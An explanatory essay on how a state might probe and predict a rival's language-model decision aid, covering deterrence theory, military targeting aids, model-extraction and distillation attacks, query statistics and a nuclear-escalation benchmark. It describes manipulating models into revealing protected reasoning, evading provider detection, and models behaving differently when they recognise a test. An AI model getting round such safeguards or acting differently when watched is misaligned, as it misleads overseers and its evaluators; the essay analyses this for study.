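# Crisis stability when adversaries can probe and predict each other's AI decision aids

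## What are AI decision aids, and what is crisis stability?

An AI decision aid is a system that assesses a situation or recommends actions to a human, who makes the decision. Several armed forces now use such aids, and some of these aids run on commercial language models closely related to public chatbots. An adversary can therefore study a system similar to the one its opponent would use in a crisis. Assessing whether this makes a crisis safer or more dangerous requires concepts from both deterrence theory and computer science.

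Suppose State A plans to blockade an island that State B has promised to protect. A's analysts believe that B's planning staff use a tuned version of a language model that anyone can rent, so they open accounts with the company that sells it and describe the blockade to the model several thousand times. They vary whether coastguard or navy ships enforce the blockade, whether food gets through, and whether anyone has died. Each time they ask what B should do, and they count how often the answer is to wait, to send escorts or to open fire. If the model recommends escorts in nine runs out of ten once food stops moving, and almost never before that, A has found what looks like B's threshold for sending escorts and can design a blockade that stays just under it.

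The analysts use probing, which means giving a system chosen inputs and recording its responses to learn how it behaves. In game theory terms, A is the predictor and B is the predictee, because A forecasts B's choice.

### Threats, promises and belief

B's promise to protect the island is an attempt at deterrence, which means persuading an adversary not to act by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Much of the vocabulary here comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who turned to nuclear strategy in the late 1950s. In *The Art of Commitment*, he gives the example of a driver who parks across a road, which deters other drivers from using it because they would have to choose to collide.

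Compellence is the use of a threat to make an adversary do something or undo what it has done. In June 1945 French troops had occupied a corner of northern Italy against Allied plans. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew, and it did. Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. The side that compels has to make the first move and set a deadline, and a demand to "go back" leaves unclear how far. His standard illustration is a blockade, which hurts slowly and leaves the next decision to the other side. Nobody dies on the first day, and there is no single moment when the other side has to respond. A's timing matters because B only has to deter the blockade before it begins, but has to compel A's ships to leave once they are on station.

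Credibility is how likely the target of a threat or promise thinks the other side is to carry it out. Schelling observed that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. B's promise to the island is open to the same doubt. One remedy is commitment, a step that limits one's own later choices so that others expect a particular response. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat even if it wants to, so an advancing enemy will expect it to fight.

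Threats also need matching assurances. "One more step and I shoot" deters a person only if he believes that stopping will keep him safe. If he expects to be shot either way, the threat gives him a reason to shoot first.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, stresses that whether a deterrent threat works depends on how the adversary perceives it. States try to shape that perception with signals, which are statements or actions meant to change what the other side believes about the sender's intentions. In the blockade case, A has also acquired information about B that B never chose to send.

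### The burglar and the surprise attack

Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking or escalating first. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether it could fail even when both sides prefer peace. The version in his book *The Strategy of Conflict* opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects the burglar to shoot. Each one's only motive to fire is pre-emption, which means attacking because one believes the other side is about to attack.

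Schelling (1980) tried to use rational choice to derive the intuitive spiral in which small fears feed on each other until one side attacks, but could not do so in his first model. He gave each player a payoff of 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do; a lone surprise attacker gets 0.5 and the victim loses 0.5. He then added a chance, known to both players, that each side will attack against its own interest, through madness, error or a preference that the payoffs misstate. When that chance is one in five for each side, both still hold back. When it is four in five, both attack. If the chance is four in five for one side and one in five for the other, the side with the lower chance has to attack in self-defence, the other side knows this, and both attack.

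In this model, either the background risk is large enough to justify shooting first, or both players can see that it is too small. Reasoning about what the other player thinks gives neither of them any further reason to shoot. Schelling acknowledged that when people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation, one person's fear can increase the other's.

The calm version depends on the strong assumption that both players know the risk figures and know that the other knows them. Real governments have neither the figures nor this shared knowledge. If A's probing suggests that B's aid recommends an early strike in one run out of five, A has an estimate that resembles one of Schelling's figures, but B does not know that A has it.

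Governments also see each other's preparations more clearly than each other's intentions. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that AI speeds up warning far more than it speeds up interpretation. When China held large exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, the activity was visible, but it could have been political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. If a government takes precautions before it knows which, it may look to the other side as if it is preparing to escalate. The commentary presents this crisis, which AI did not cause, as the setting that AI systems are entering.

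Writers often treat crisis stability as the same thing as "strategic stability", a looser term. Edward Warner, an American representative at the New START arms talks, found that people use the looser term in three broad ways (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). The narrowest combines crisis stability in the nuclear sense, the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first, with arms race stability, the absence of incentives to build more of them. In a joint statement of June 1990, Washington and Moscow adopted a narrow meaning, summarised by Troitskiy (2021) as the lack of incentives to conduct a nuclear strike. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, strategic stability usually rests on a secure second strike, meaning that each side can absorb a large nuclear attack and still deliver an overwhelming one in return. Crisis stability excludes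 the arms race, but it applies equally to crises in which nobody has mentioned nuclear weapons, such as a blockade.

### What a decision aid does

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews decision aids that mostly American companies and agencies were promoting, and sorts their tasks into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness covers combining drone video, radar and other feeds into one picture (data fusion) and spotting anomalies, such as a ship that moves oddly. Planning includes matching weapons to targets and drafting candidate plans, which the military calls "courses of action". Prediction includes warning that an opponent is preparing for war and estimating a plan's chance of success. Vendors tend to sell all three in one product.

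Probasco and colleagues are most doubtful about prediction. Even with dense measurements and well-understood physics, meteorologists can forecast reliably only about a week ahead. Human decisions are harder to observe and explain. Yet in a crisis, forecasts and draft plans are the outputs that bear on whether to wait or strike, and the ones an adversary would most like to see.

A decision aid only makes recommendations, whereas an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target itself. An automated nuclear launch system is even less like a decision aid, since it can pass on an order without a fresh human judgement. The distinction has legal consequences in the United States. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover systems that rank targets or courses of action, on the presumption that a human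 still decides.

They think the presumption is flawed, and their example shows why. An aid combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks one and asks for strike options. The target prepares to move, so the analyst asks again, this time using only aircraft already in the area, and the aid returns a plan with a bigger bomb and a higher estimate of harm. An officer then authorises the strike or refuses it. The officer decides, but only on options the aid has selected, and time pressure makes those options difficult to check. Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, makes the officer less independent than the formal procedure suggests.

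### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented aid of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the US military. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision software marks possible targets on live video with a yellow box. When a user selects one, a recommendation algorithm proposes aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell performed as well as a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that used more than 2,000 people.

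Maven later added a language model, Anthropic's Claude. A former technology chief of the programme has said that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. These tasks are much closer to crisis advice than marking objects in video is.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at about ten times what was possible before the system existed. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post and the Guardian, describes a system that suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, recommended weapons taking stock levels into account, and assessed the legal grounds for a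 strike. RTÉ reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, insisted that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

It is harder to say how well the system performed. The Pentagon and Palantir both declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026). On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in the city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, and cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its own findings. O'Connor also quotes the former American official Steven Feldstein, who thinks leaders mistook the speed and number of strikes for progress towards winning.

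The war offers two facts relevant to the blockade case. First, an adversary can learn which model family its opponent uses. Iran publicly named both Maven and Claude in November 2026, according to International Business Times' *Iran Accuses US Of Using Palantir And Anthropic AI In War* (2026). That knowledge can become outdated, since the Pentagon has fallen out with Anthropic and signed agreements with other suppliers. Second, officers used a decision aid at great scale in a war that had already started. This is weaker evidence about crises, because choosing the next target differs from choosing whether to fight, and the public accounts of Maven are mostly about choosing targets.

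### The wider debate about AI and strategic stability

Most writing on AI and strategic stability concerns accidents, speed and the survival of nuclear forces. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sets out both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). Pessimists note that a warning algorithm would have to learn from simulated nuclear attacks, for lack of real ones, and that officers might trust it too much. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a computer's report of incoming American missiles to be false; an officer who trusted the computer more might not have. AI surveillance could also expose mobile missiles and submarines, putting pressure on their owner to use them early. Optimists reply that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to keep control, so both have reasons to avoid reckless automation. They also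 argue that a mobile launcher can be hard to hit even once found, since it moves while the order to strike is being sent, and that quicker detection could give leaders more time to think. Lonergan adds that deterrence tends to fail when states misjudge each other, so more accurate forecasts of an adversary's behaviour should help it hold.

Horowitz argues that the answer depends on how confident states are in the technology and, above all, in their second-strike forces. Trust in a new technology often starts too high, which is when automation bias does most harm, then falls too low after disappointments and settles near the right level with experience. A government that is sure its weapons would survive an attack has little reason to accept a risky system for the sake of speed, while one that fears a disarming strike, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, has more. He concedes that the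 evidence to test this does not yet exist. The argument is persuasive about where dangerous nuclear automation is likely to appear, but it is less useful for the blockade. Even if nobody can find B's submarines, a predictable decision aid could still reveal how much pressure on the island B will tolerate.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Most services pick partly at random, in line with the probabilities. Suppose that after the words "State B should respond by" the model assigns "sending" a probability of 60 per cent and "opening" 25 per cent. One run may continue with sending escorts and another with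 opening talks, and the rest of each answer builds on that choice. Many current models also write out lengthy reasoning before they answer, which gives two runs more chances to diverge.

An operator can set the software to always choose the most likely token. This removes most of the variation, but small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. The probabilities themselves also depend on the wording of the question, earlier exchanges in the conversation, instructions the user never sees, documents the system has looked up, and the version of the model.

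This is why A's analysts ask thousands of times. Each answer is a single draw, so they need many answers to the same wording to estimate how often the aid gives each one. If the true rate of "send escorts" is 30 per cent, a thousand independent runs will usually put the estimate within three percentage points of it. Probasco and colleagues illustrate the limit of such estimates with a coin. Enough flips will show that it is fair, but not how the next one will land. If B's staff ask their aid once and act on the answer, A knows the odds but not which answer B will get. A can still predict the answer with confidence if the aid gives it 99 per cent of the time.

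### How an adversary can learn about an aid

The model A's analysts rent is a public model, which anyone, including an adversary, can query or download. B's staff use a fielded aid, the version a government uses in practice, with its own instructions, data and tuning. A can learn about the fielded aid in three ways: stealing the system or its records, watching how B reacts to provocations, and querying the related public model.

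A would learn the most by stealing the aid itself. With a copy of the system B uses, A could test its blockade on it. The records might be even more useful, because they could show what B's officers asked, what the aid answered and which advice they followed. But the system is on classified networks, and getting caught is dangerous. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that a state that discovers a compromised AI system may begin to doubt that its critical capabilities would work or survive, and may escalate deliberately if war already looks close. The warning is more about interference with the system than copying, but the victim may not be able to tell which has happened, since an intruder who can read a system may also have planted false data or a hidden trigger in it.

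The old method is to watch how B reacts to small provocations. A sends a patrol boat over a line, or holds an exercise a little closer than last year, and notes how fast B responds and with what. Schelling compared this sort of low-level intrusion to a driver who nudges the fender of the car blocking his way. If the car yields, he keeps going, and if it doesn't, he can stop and call it an accident. A sees B's real behaviour, which also reflects the influence of ministers, lawyers and allies, so it learns little about the aid because it cannot separate the aid's advice from everything else that shaped the response. A also gets only a handful of trials, and any of them could start a crisis.

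Questioning a public model costs little and provokes nobody. A's analysts can use an API, the interface through which outside users query a model, though the company that runs the model may notice them. They can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run privately, so that no outsider sees the questions. They can pose the blockade scenario ten thousand times, changing one detail at a time, which no navy could do at sea. But the answers come from a model related to B's aid, and A has to guess how similar the two are.

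## What can an adversary learn by questioning a model?

A's analysts send text through the API and get text back, including the model's recommendation to wait, send escorts or open fire. Some providers also return how likely the model was to pick each of the top few tokens, and some return a summary of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, stay on the provider's computers.

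Outsiders can still learn a good deal about a model from its answers, because those answers follow patterns. For ten years computer scientists have used these patterns to reconstruct parts of models or to train imitations, mostly to study the risk of commercial theft. A's task is easier than a thief's because A only needs to forecast what one model will recommend in one kind of crisis, not reproduce the model's other abilities.

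### Reconstructing a model from its answers

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) demonstrated the idea on two services, BigML and Amazon, that sold predictions from much simpler models. Suppose such a service takes three facts about a blockade: whether the ships are naval (x₁), whether food has stopped (x₂) and how many people have died (x₃). It returns p, the probability that B sends escorts. A common kind of model, logistic regression, computes p from this equation:

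ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

The attacker chooses the facts and reads p from the answer, which leaves four unknowns, the constant b and the three weights. Four well-chosen queries give four equations, and solving them yields an exact copy of the model. The obvious defence is to withhold p and return only the label, "escorts" or "no escorts". An attacker can still train a copy on the labels, but less effectively.

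Nobody can solve for a language model's billions of parameters this way, but A could fit the small equation above to the model's recommendations and get a rough imitation of the part of its behaviour that A cares about. If deaths affect the recommendations only once food has stopped, for example, an equation that simply adds the two effects will get both wrong.

A provider that returns token scores also reveals part of the model's internal structure. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers, called the hidden state, by a large matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, but a small model's hidden state may have only about a thousand entries. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the matrix's thousand or so columns. An outsider who collects enough lists will find that, past a certain number, each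 new list is a combination of earlier ones. That number is the size of the hidden state. The lists also determine the matrix, up to a change of coordinates.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20 and found hidden states of 1,024 and 2,048 entries. For the more widely used gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the hidden-state size and estimated that extracting the whole matrix would cost less than $2,000 in queries. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used the same bottleneck to tell models apart. Each model's score lists fall in their own narrow region, so one complete list can identify the model that produced it, and comparing lists over time can reveal certain kinds of update. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024)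 reports, in a survey of earlier attacks, that other researchers have extracted the rule by which the software picks tokens and prompts used to adapt a model.

These models are now obsolete, and A could not learn from a copy of one layer whether the model favours escorts. The fingerprint is more useful. B's aid is on a classified network, so A will not normally see its scores, but A could use the fingerprint to notice when the provider has changed the public model.

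A model's output scores can also reveal details of the input that the question did not mention. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a simple classifier, trained on as few as 100 examples, could use the 20 highest scores, about what a standard API exposes, to guess many such details more often than chance. Those guesses can still be far from reliable, and A already knows what is in its own questions. The leak would matter if A somehow obtained scores from B's system, where the input might include an intelligence report.

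Scores are useful to A mainly because they reduce the number of queries it needs. If the model must answer in one word and the API reports a 23 per cent probability for "fire", one query gives the rate that would otherwise take many hundreds of answers to estimate. This works poorly on models that reason before answering. Their reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time they reach the final word, so the score for that word may be close to 100 per cent in one run and close to zero in the next. A must then estimate the rate by counting answers over many runs.

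### Training an imitation

Distillation is the standard way to imitate a language model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, describes it as training a second model on the first one's outputs to give it the first one's knowledge and abilities. The larger model is called the "teacher" and the smaller one the "student". Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but most providers forbid customers to distill them without permission.

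A student model would be useful to A because A's analysts could question it in private for as long as they liked. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, distillation passes on general reasoning ability, even in subjects the copied exchanges barely touch, while the teacher's safeguards do not carry over. So a student can match its teacher's skill and still differ in what it is willing to do, and it could easily differ in how readily it recommends force. To copy that tendency, A would have to train the student on crisis questions, and once it had collected enough answers to do so, it could estimate the tendency directly by counting how often they recommended force.

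Some distillers try to extract a model's full reasoning because it makes better training material than answers alone, which is why several providers show only a summary. Full reasoning would also be useful to A, since it might show which detail of the blockade tipped the recommendation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes operators who manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking any encryption. By November the company had largely closed this route, at least in its own tests. The average success rate of such attempts fell from 54.0 per cent on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). A loses little from this, because it can change one detail at a time and see whether the recommendation changes, which is better evidence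 of what affects the recommendation than the model's written explanation.

### The mass questioning of American models

In February 2026, American AI companies published figures showing how many questions a determined outsider can ask. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Google's Gemini model write out its full reasoning in languages other than English. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese developer MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

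The numbers then grew. In June Anthropic wrote to two American senators about operators linked to Alibaba, who had used some 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, as the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) reported. Anthropic's September report covers an overlapping period and names seven Chinese developers. It gives totals for five of them:

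| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts, for part of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | over 3,500 on the busiest days |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | none given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

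Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek also forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies, while the customers believed they were using a Chinese model.

The figures come from companies with a commercial interest, and outsiders cannot check most of them. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked the September campaign to Moonshot. The NSA, CISA and FBI support the general picture in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse six firms of collecting millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and judge that the Chinese government was probably aware. Google blames a wider group of private companies and researchers worldwide.

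None of this is evidence that anyone has questioned a model to predict a government's behaviour. The campaigns went after coding, reasoning and the ability to carry out long tasks, because competing developers want to copy those abilities. The state-backed groups that Google tracked used Gemini for phishing, coding and research on targets. Still, a military probing effort could be thousands of times smaller than these campaigns and look different, so the lack of a report is weak evidence that none has taken place.

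### How many answers A needs

Suppose that, for one version of the blockade, the model recommends opening fire in 23 per cent of its answers. A doesn't know this and wants an estimate within two percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The number of independent answers it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the true rate, E is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the average that covers 95 per cent of a bell curve. With p at 0.23 and E at 0.02, n is about 1,700 answers. Halving the margin to one point quadruples n to about 6,800. Since A doesn't know p beforehand, it might plan for the worst case, a rate of 50 per cent, which takes about 2,400 answers for a two-point margin.

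Comparing two versions takes about twice as many answers as testing one. If one death raises the rate from 23 to 27 per cent, A needs roughly 1,800 answers to each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the change with the usual statistical test.

A also wants to map the whole range of blockades it might choose. Varying who enforces the blockade (coastguard or navy), whether food is let through, and how many people die (none, one or ten) gives 12 combinations, which take about 20,400 answers at 1,700 each. Adding five possible durations and five ways of wording the question makes 300 combinations and 510,000 answers. Collecting those would take two and a half days at the average pace of Zhipu's campaign, or about four hours at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day.

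Sensible analysts would need far fewer answers, because they would look for the threshold first and measure it afterwards. A hundred answers per combination put the estimate within about eight percentage points. If the model goes from almost never recommending escorts to recommending them nine times in ten when food stops moving, twenty answers on each side of the threshold will show the change. Large samples are necessary only where the model's advice changes gradually.

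Repeating a prompt reduces only sampling error. After 1,700 runs A knows precisely how the model answers one particular text. But B's officers will describe the blockade in their own words, with different facts in a different order, and the rate for their text could be well above or below 23 per cent, however many times A repeats its own. A would therefore do better to use its queries on new wordings than to measure the rate for one wording more precisely.

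### Advice the model almost never gives

Some recommendations matter even if they are very rare. If the model advises a first strike on A's ships once in 1,000 answers, the chance of seeing that advice at least once in n answers is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 3,000 answers. Conversely, if 3,000 answers contain no such advice, A can be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

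If A sees the advice once, it learns that the advice is possible but very little about how often it comes up. A single case in 3,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 540 to one in 120,000. Even a rate of one in 1,000 may matter. If B's staff consult their aid 500 times during a crisis, and each answer has that chance of recommending a strike, they have about a 39 per cent chance of seeing the recommendation at least once, though they may ignore it.

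Counting is impractical for much rarer behaviours. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Jones and colleagues, offers a way to extrapolate instead. It gives each wording of a question an "elicitation probability", the chance that this wording produces the behaviour. That chance is almost zero for most wordings but may be much higher for a few, and when people ask a great many questions, those few produce most of the occurrences. The method uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what would happen across far more questions than anyone has tested.

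Suppose the worst of 100 wordings produces strike advice once in a million answers, the worst of 1,000 wordings once in 100,000, and the worst of 10,000 wordings once in 10,000. If the pattern holds, the worst of 100,000 wordings will produce it about once in 1,000.

Developers want such forecasts to find failures before millions of customers do. A could use them to judge whether B's aid might urge a strike under some description of events that A has not thought of. But the forecasts assume that future questions resemble the tested ones, which A's analysts wrote and which may differ from those B would ask. The method also needs the probabilities the model assigns to its outputs, which an API may not supply, because asking the same question a few thousand times cannot measure a one-in-a-million chance.

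### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model gives A's analysts the probability of every possible next token, given the text before it. They can calculate the probability of a particular sentence, such as an order to fire, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the sentence has six tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, its probability is one in a million. A single calculation gives this figure, whereas A would need about 3 million runs to have a good chance of seeing the sentence once. As with scores from an API, the exact figure applies only to one fixed text before the sentence. If the model reasons first, A has to average over many different pieces of reasoning.

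Once A has downloaded the model, no company can log A's questions, close A's account or tamper with the answers, though the website that hosts the file may record the download. The file doesn't change, so an estimate made in March still applies to that file in November. A can also give the model its own guesses at B's instructions, or fine-tune it on B's published doctrine, and see whether the recommendations change.

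How much B gains by using a closed model instead is debatable. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the gain is small, because attackers can extract training data and parameters through an API alone, and because the public can use the commercial models underneath military versions whether their weights are open or closed. They were writing about the spread of military AI, where what matters is whether an adversary can obtain a capability at all. For an adversary trying to forecast a model's advice, the difference between measuring an open model exactly in private and sampling a closed one under monitoring is larger than they allow. Some models are also no longer open to public questioning. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and reported no distillation attempts against either.

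### Detection, updates and recognised tests

Providers look for patterns across accounts because a single question seldom reveals its purpose. Anthropic lists three signs of distillation: huge volume in a few narrow areas, very repetitive prompts, and content that would be valuable for training. It traced campaigns through IP addresses, shared payment methods and metadata that in one case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Google's systems detected the 100,000-prompt campaign while it was still running. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI bans linked accounts by the thousand, and in some weeks by the tens of thousands.

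The campaigns have continued anyway. Toner (2026) testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the leading companies' efforts against misuse have had "mixed success" and that stricter checks make a product harder for everyone to use. A's questioning would also be on a much smaller scale, and so harder to detect. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February averaged roughly 700 per account. At that rate, A's 12 combinations would take about 30 accounts, and questions about a blockade could pass for the work of a university seminar. Detection is more likely to embarrass A than to stop it, since anyone who read a log full of blockade questions could guess at A's intentions.

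Besides banning accounts, a provider can use less visible defences, such as the real-time ones that Google Threat Intelligence Group says can make a student model trained on Gemini's outputs perform worse. Any defence that secretly alters the answers would also distort A's estimates, and A might never find out. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese firms run quality checks to catch this sort of countermeasure. A distiller that meets strong defences can switch models, as Zhipu did when it gave up on Anthropic's Fable model for ones whose safeguards it thought weaker. A can't switch, because it needs answers from the model that B's aid resembles.

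Updates cause a different problem, because A needs to question the version that B uses. That may be last year's model, which the provider may already have withdrawn from public sale. A distiller, by contrast, always wants the newest model. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A can cheaply repeat 20,400 questions after each release, but it needs spies to find out which release B's staff have installed.

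The hardest limit to measure is that recent language models can sometimes recognize a test and may answer more cautiously as a result. A crisis between "State A" and "State B" with three neatly defined options looks very much like a test, whereas B's officers will be pasting in real cables about a real island. If the model treats the two differently, all the answers A collects will be off in the same direction, and asking 10,000 more times will not correct the error. The model's reasoning may mention that the scenario is a test, but A's analysts may not see this because the API gives them at most a summary of the reasoning.

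A can reduce the risk that the model recognises a test by hiding the question in realistic material, such as invented patrol reports and press statements, and comparing the results with those for the bare scenario. Matching results are mildly reassuring. If they differ, A still has to work out whether the model recognised the bare version as a test or was responding to the added detail.

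## How consistent is the advice that language models give in a crisis?

A's analysts can measure how often the public model recommends sending escorts. How useful that figure is depends on what A wants to predict and how consistent the model's advice is. A might want to predict the single answer that B's staff will read, or how often each answer would come up if they asked a hundred times. Either prediction might fail if someone describes the blockade in different words, or if the blockade itself changes.

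Suppose that for one description of the blockade the model recommends escorts 60 per cent of the time, talks 30 per cent and opening fire 10 per cent. If A predicts that the next answer will be escorts, it will be wrong four times in ten. The chance that five runs all agree is only 0.6⁵ + 0.3⁵ + 0.1⁵, or about 8 per cent, so anyone who tried the model five times would probably call it erratic. But many runs would clearly show how often the model gives each answer.

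A may need to know only how often the model recommends each response. Suppose A values talks at +10, escorts at −2 and coming under fire at −100, and B does whatever its aid advises. The blockade is then worth an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 × 100 = −8.2, so A should keep its ships at home. If the model recommended firing in only 1 per cent of answers and talks in 39 per cent, the average would be +1.7. A can therefore plan without being able to predict the model's next answer, although an average is less reassuring to a government that will run the blockade only once.

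### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

The best recent evidence comes from *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. It uses 151 scenarios written by two specialists in international security. Of these, 76 ask how far to escalate a crisis, and 25 each ask whether to join an arms control agreement, how hard to act against another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. Filling in real countries and extra sentences turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, which gave 380,560 responses.

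In one escalation scenario, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The model, instructed to advise on nuclear decisions, must choose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Jensen and colleagues count either of the last two as a "nuclear option". A model that picked at random would choose one 40 per cent of the time. The models' rates ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

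The table shows the escalation results. "Mixed" is the share of prompts for which a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | Nuclear options, all countries | All five runs agree | Mixed | Nuclear options, advising the US | Nuclear options, advising North Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% | 47% | 17% | 8.2% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 25% | 42% | 12.5% | 39.0% |
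| ERNIE 4.5 | 8.3% | 49% | 17% | 5.9% | 19.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2% | 72% | 13% | 9.9% | 33.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 22.9% | 31% | 34% | 12.6% | 55.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.1% | 47% | 21% | 9.8% | 30.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9.7% | 36% | 20% | 5.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.5% | 37% | 27% | 12.1% | 33.2% |

Newer models have since overtaken all eight, though B's aid may also run on an older one.

Averaged over the models, all five runs agreed on 43 per cent of escalation prompts, at least four agreed on 67 per cent, and at least three agreed on about 85 per cent. A forecaster who knew the most common answer to each prompt would therefore have predicted about four-fifths of the runs correctly. Many of the disagreements were minor, such as threatening conventional force in one run and using it in another. The serious disagreements were on the 24 per cent of prompts that drew both nuclear and non-nuclear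 answers, especially the 11 per cent for which a model recommended no escalation in one run and a nuclear option in another.

Some of this variation may come from the order of the options rather than random sampling, because the software shuffled the options on every run and models can favour certain positions on a list. The effect was small for escalation. Each of the five positions received between 17 and 23 per cent of a model's answers, compared with the 20 per cent expected if position had no effect.

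Two models that recommend nuclear use at the same overall rate can differ greatly in how predictable they are. A model with a 15 per cent rate might have a 15 per cent chance of giving a nuclear answer to any prompt, in which case A could only estimate the odds, even if it knew the exact prompt. Or the model might always recommend a nuclear option for 15 per cent of prompts and never for the others, in which case A could predict every answer once it knew the exact prompt. DeepSeek is closer to the first kind, since 78 per cent of its nuclear answers came from mixed prompts, which drew a nuclear answer on some runs but not others. Gemini is closer to the second kind. It was the most consistent model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often.

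Jensen and colleagues conclude that a single run can't characterise a model, and Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) gives the same warning to officials who test models before buying them. This is less of a risk for A's analysts, who can ask thousands of times, than for B's staff, who may ask once and assume the model would answer the same way every time.

### Country, pressure and subject

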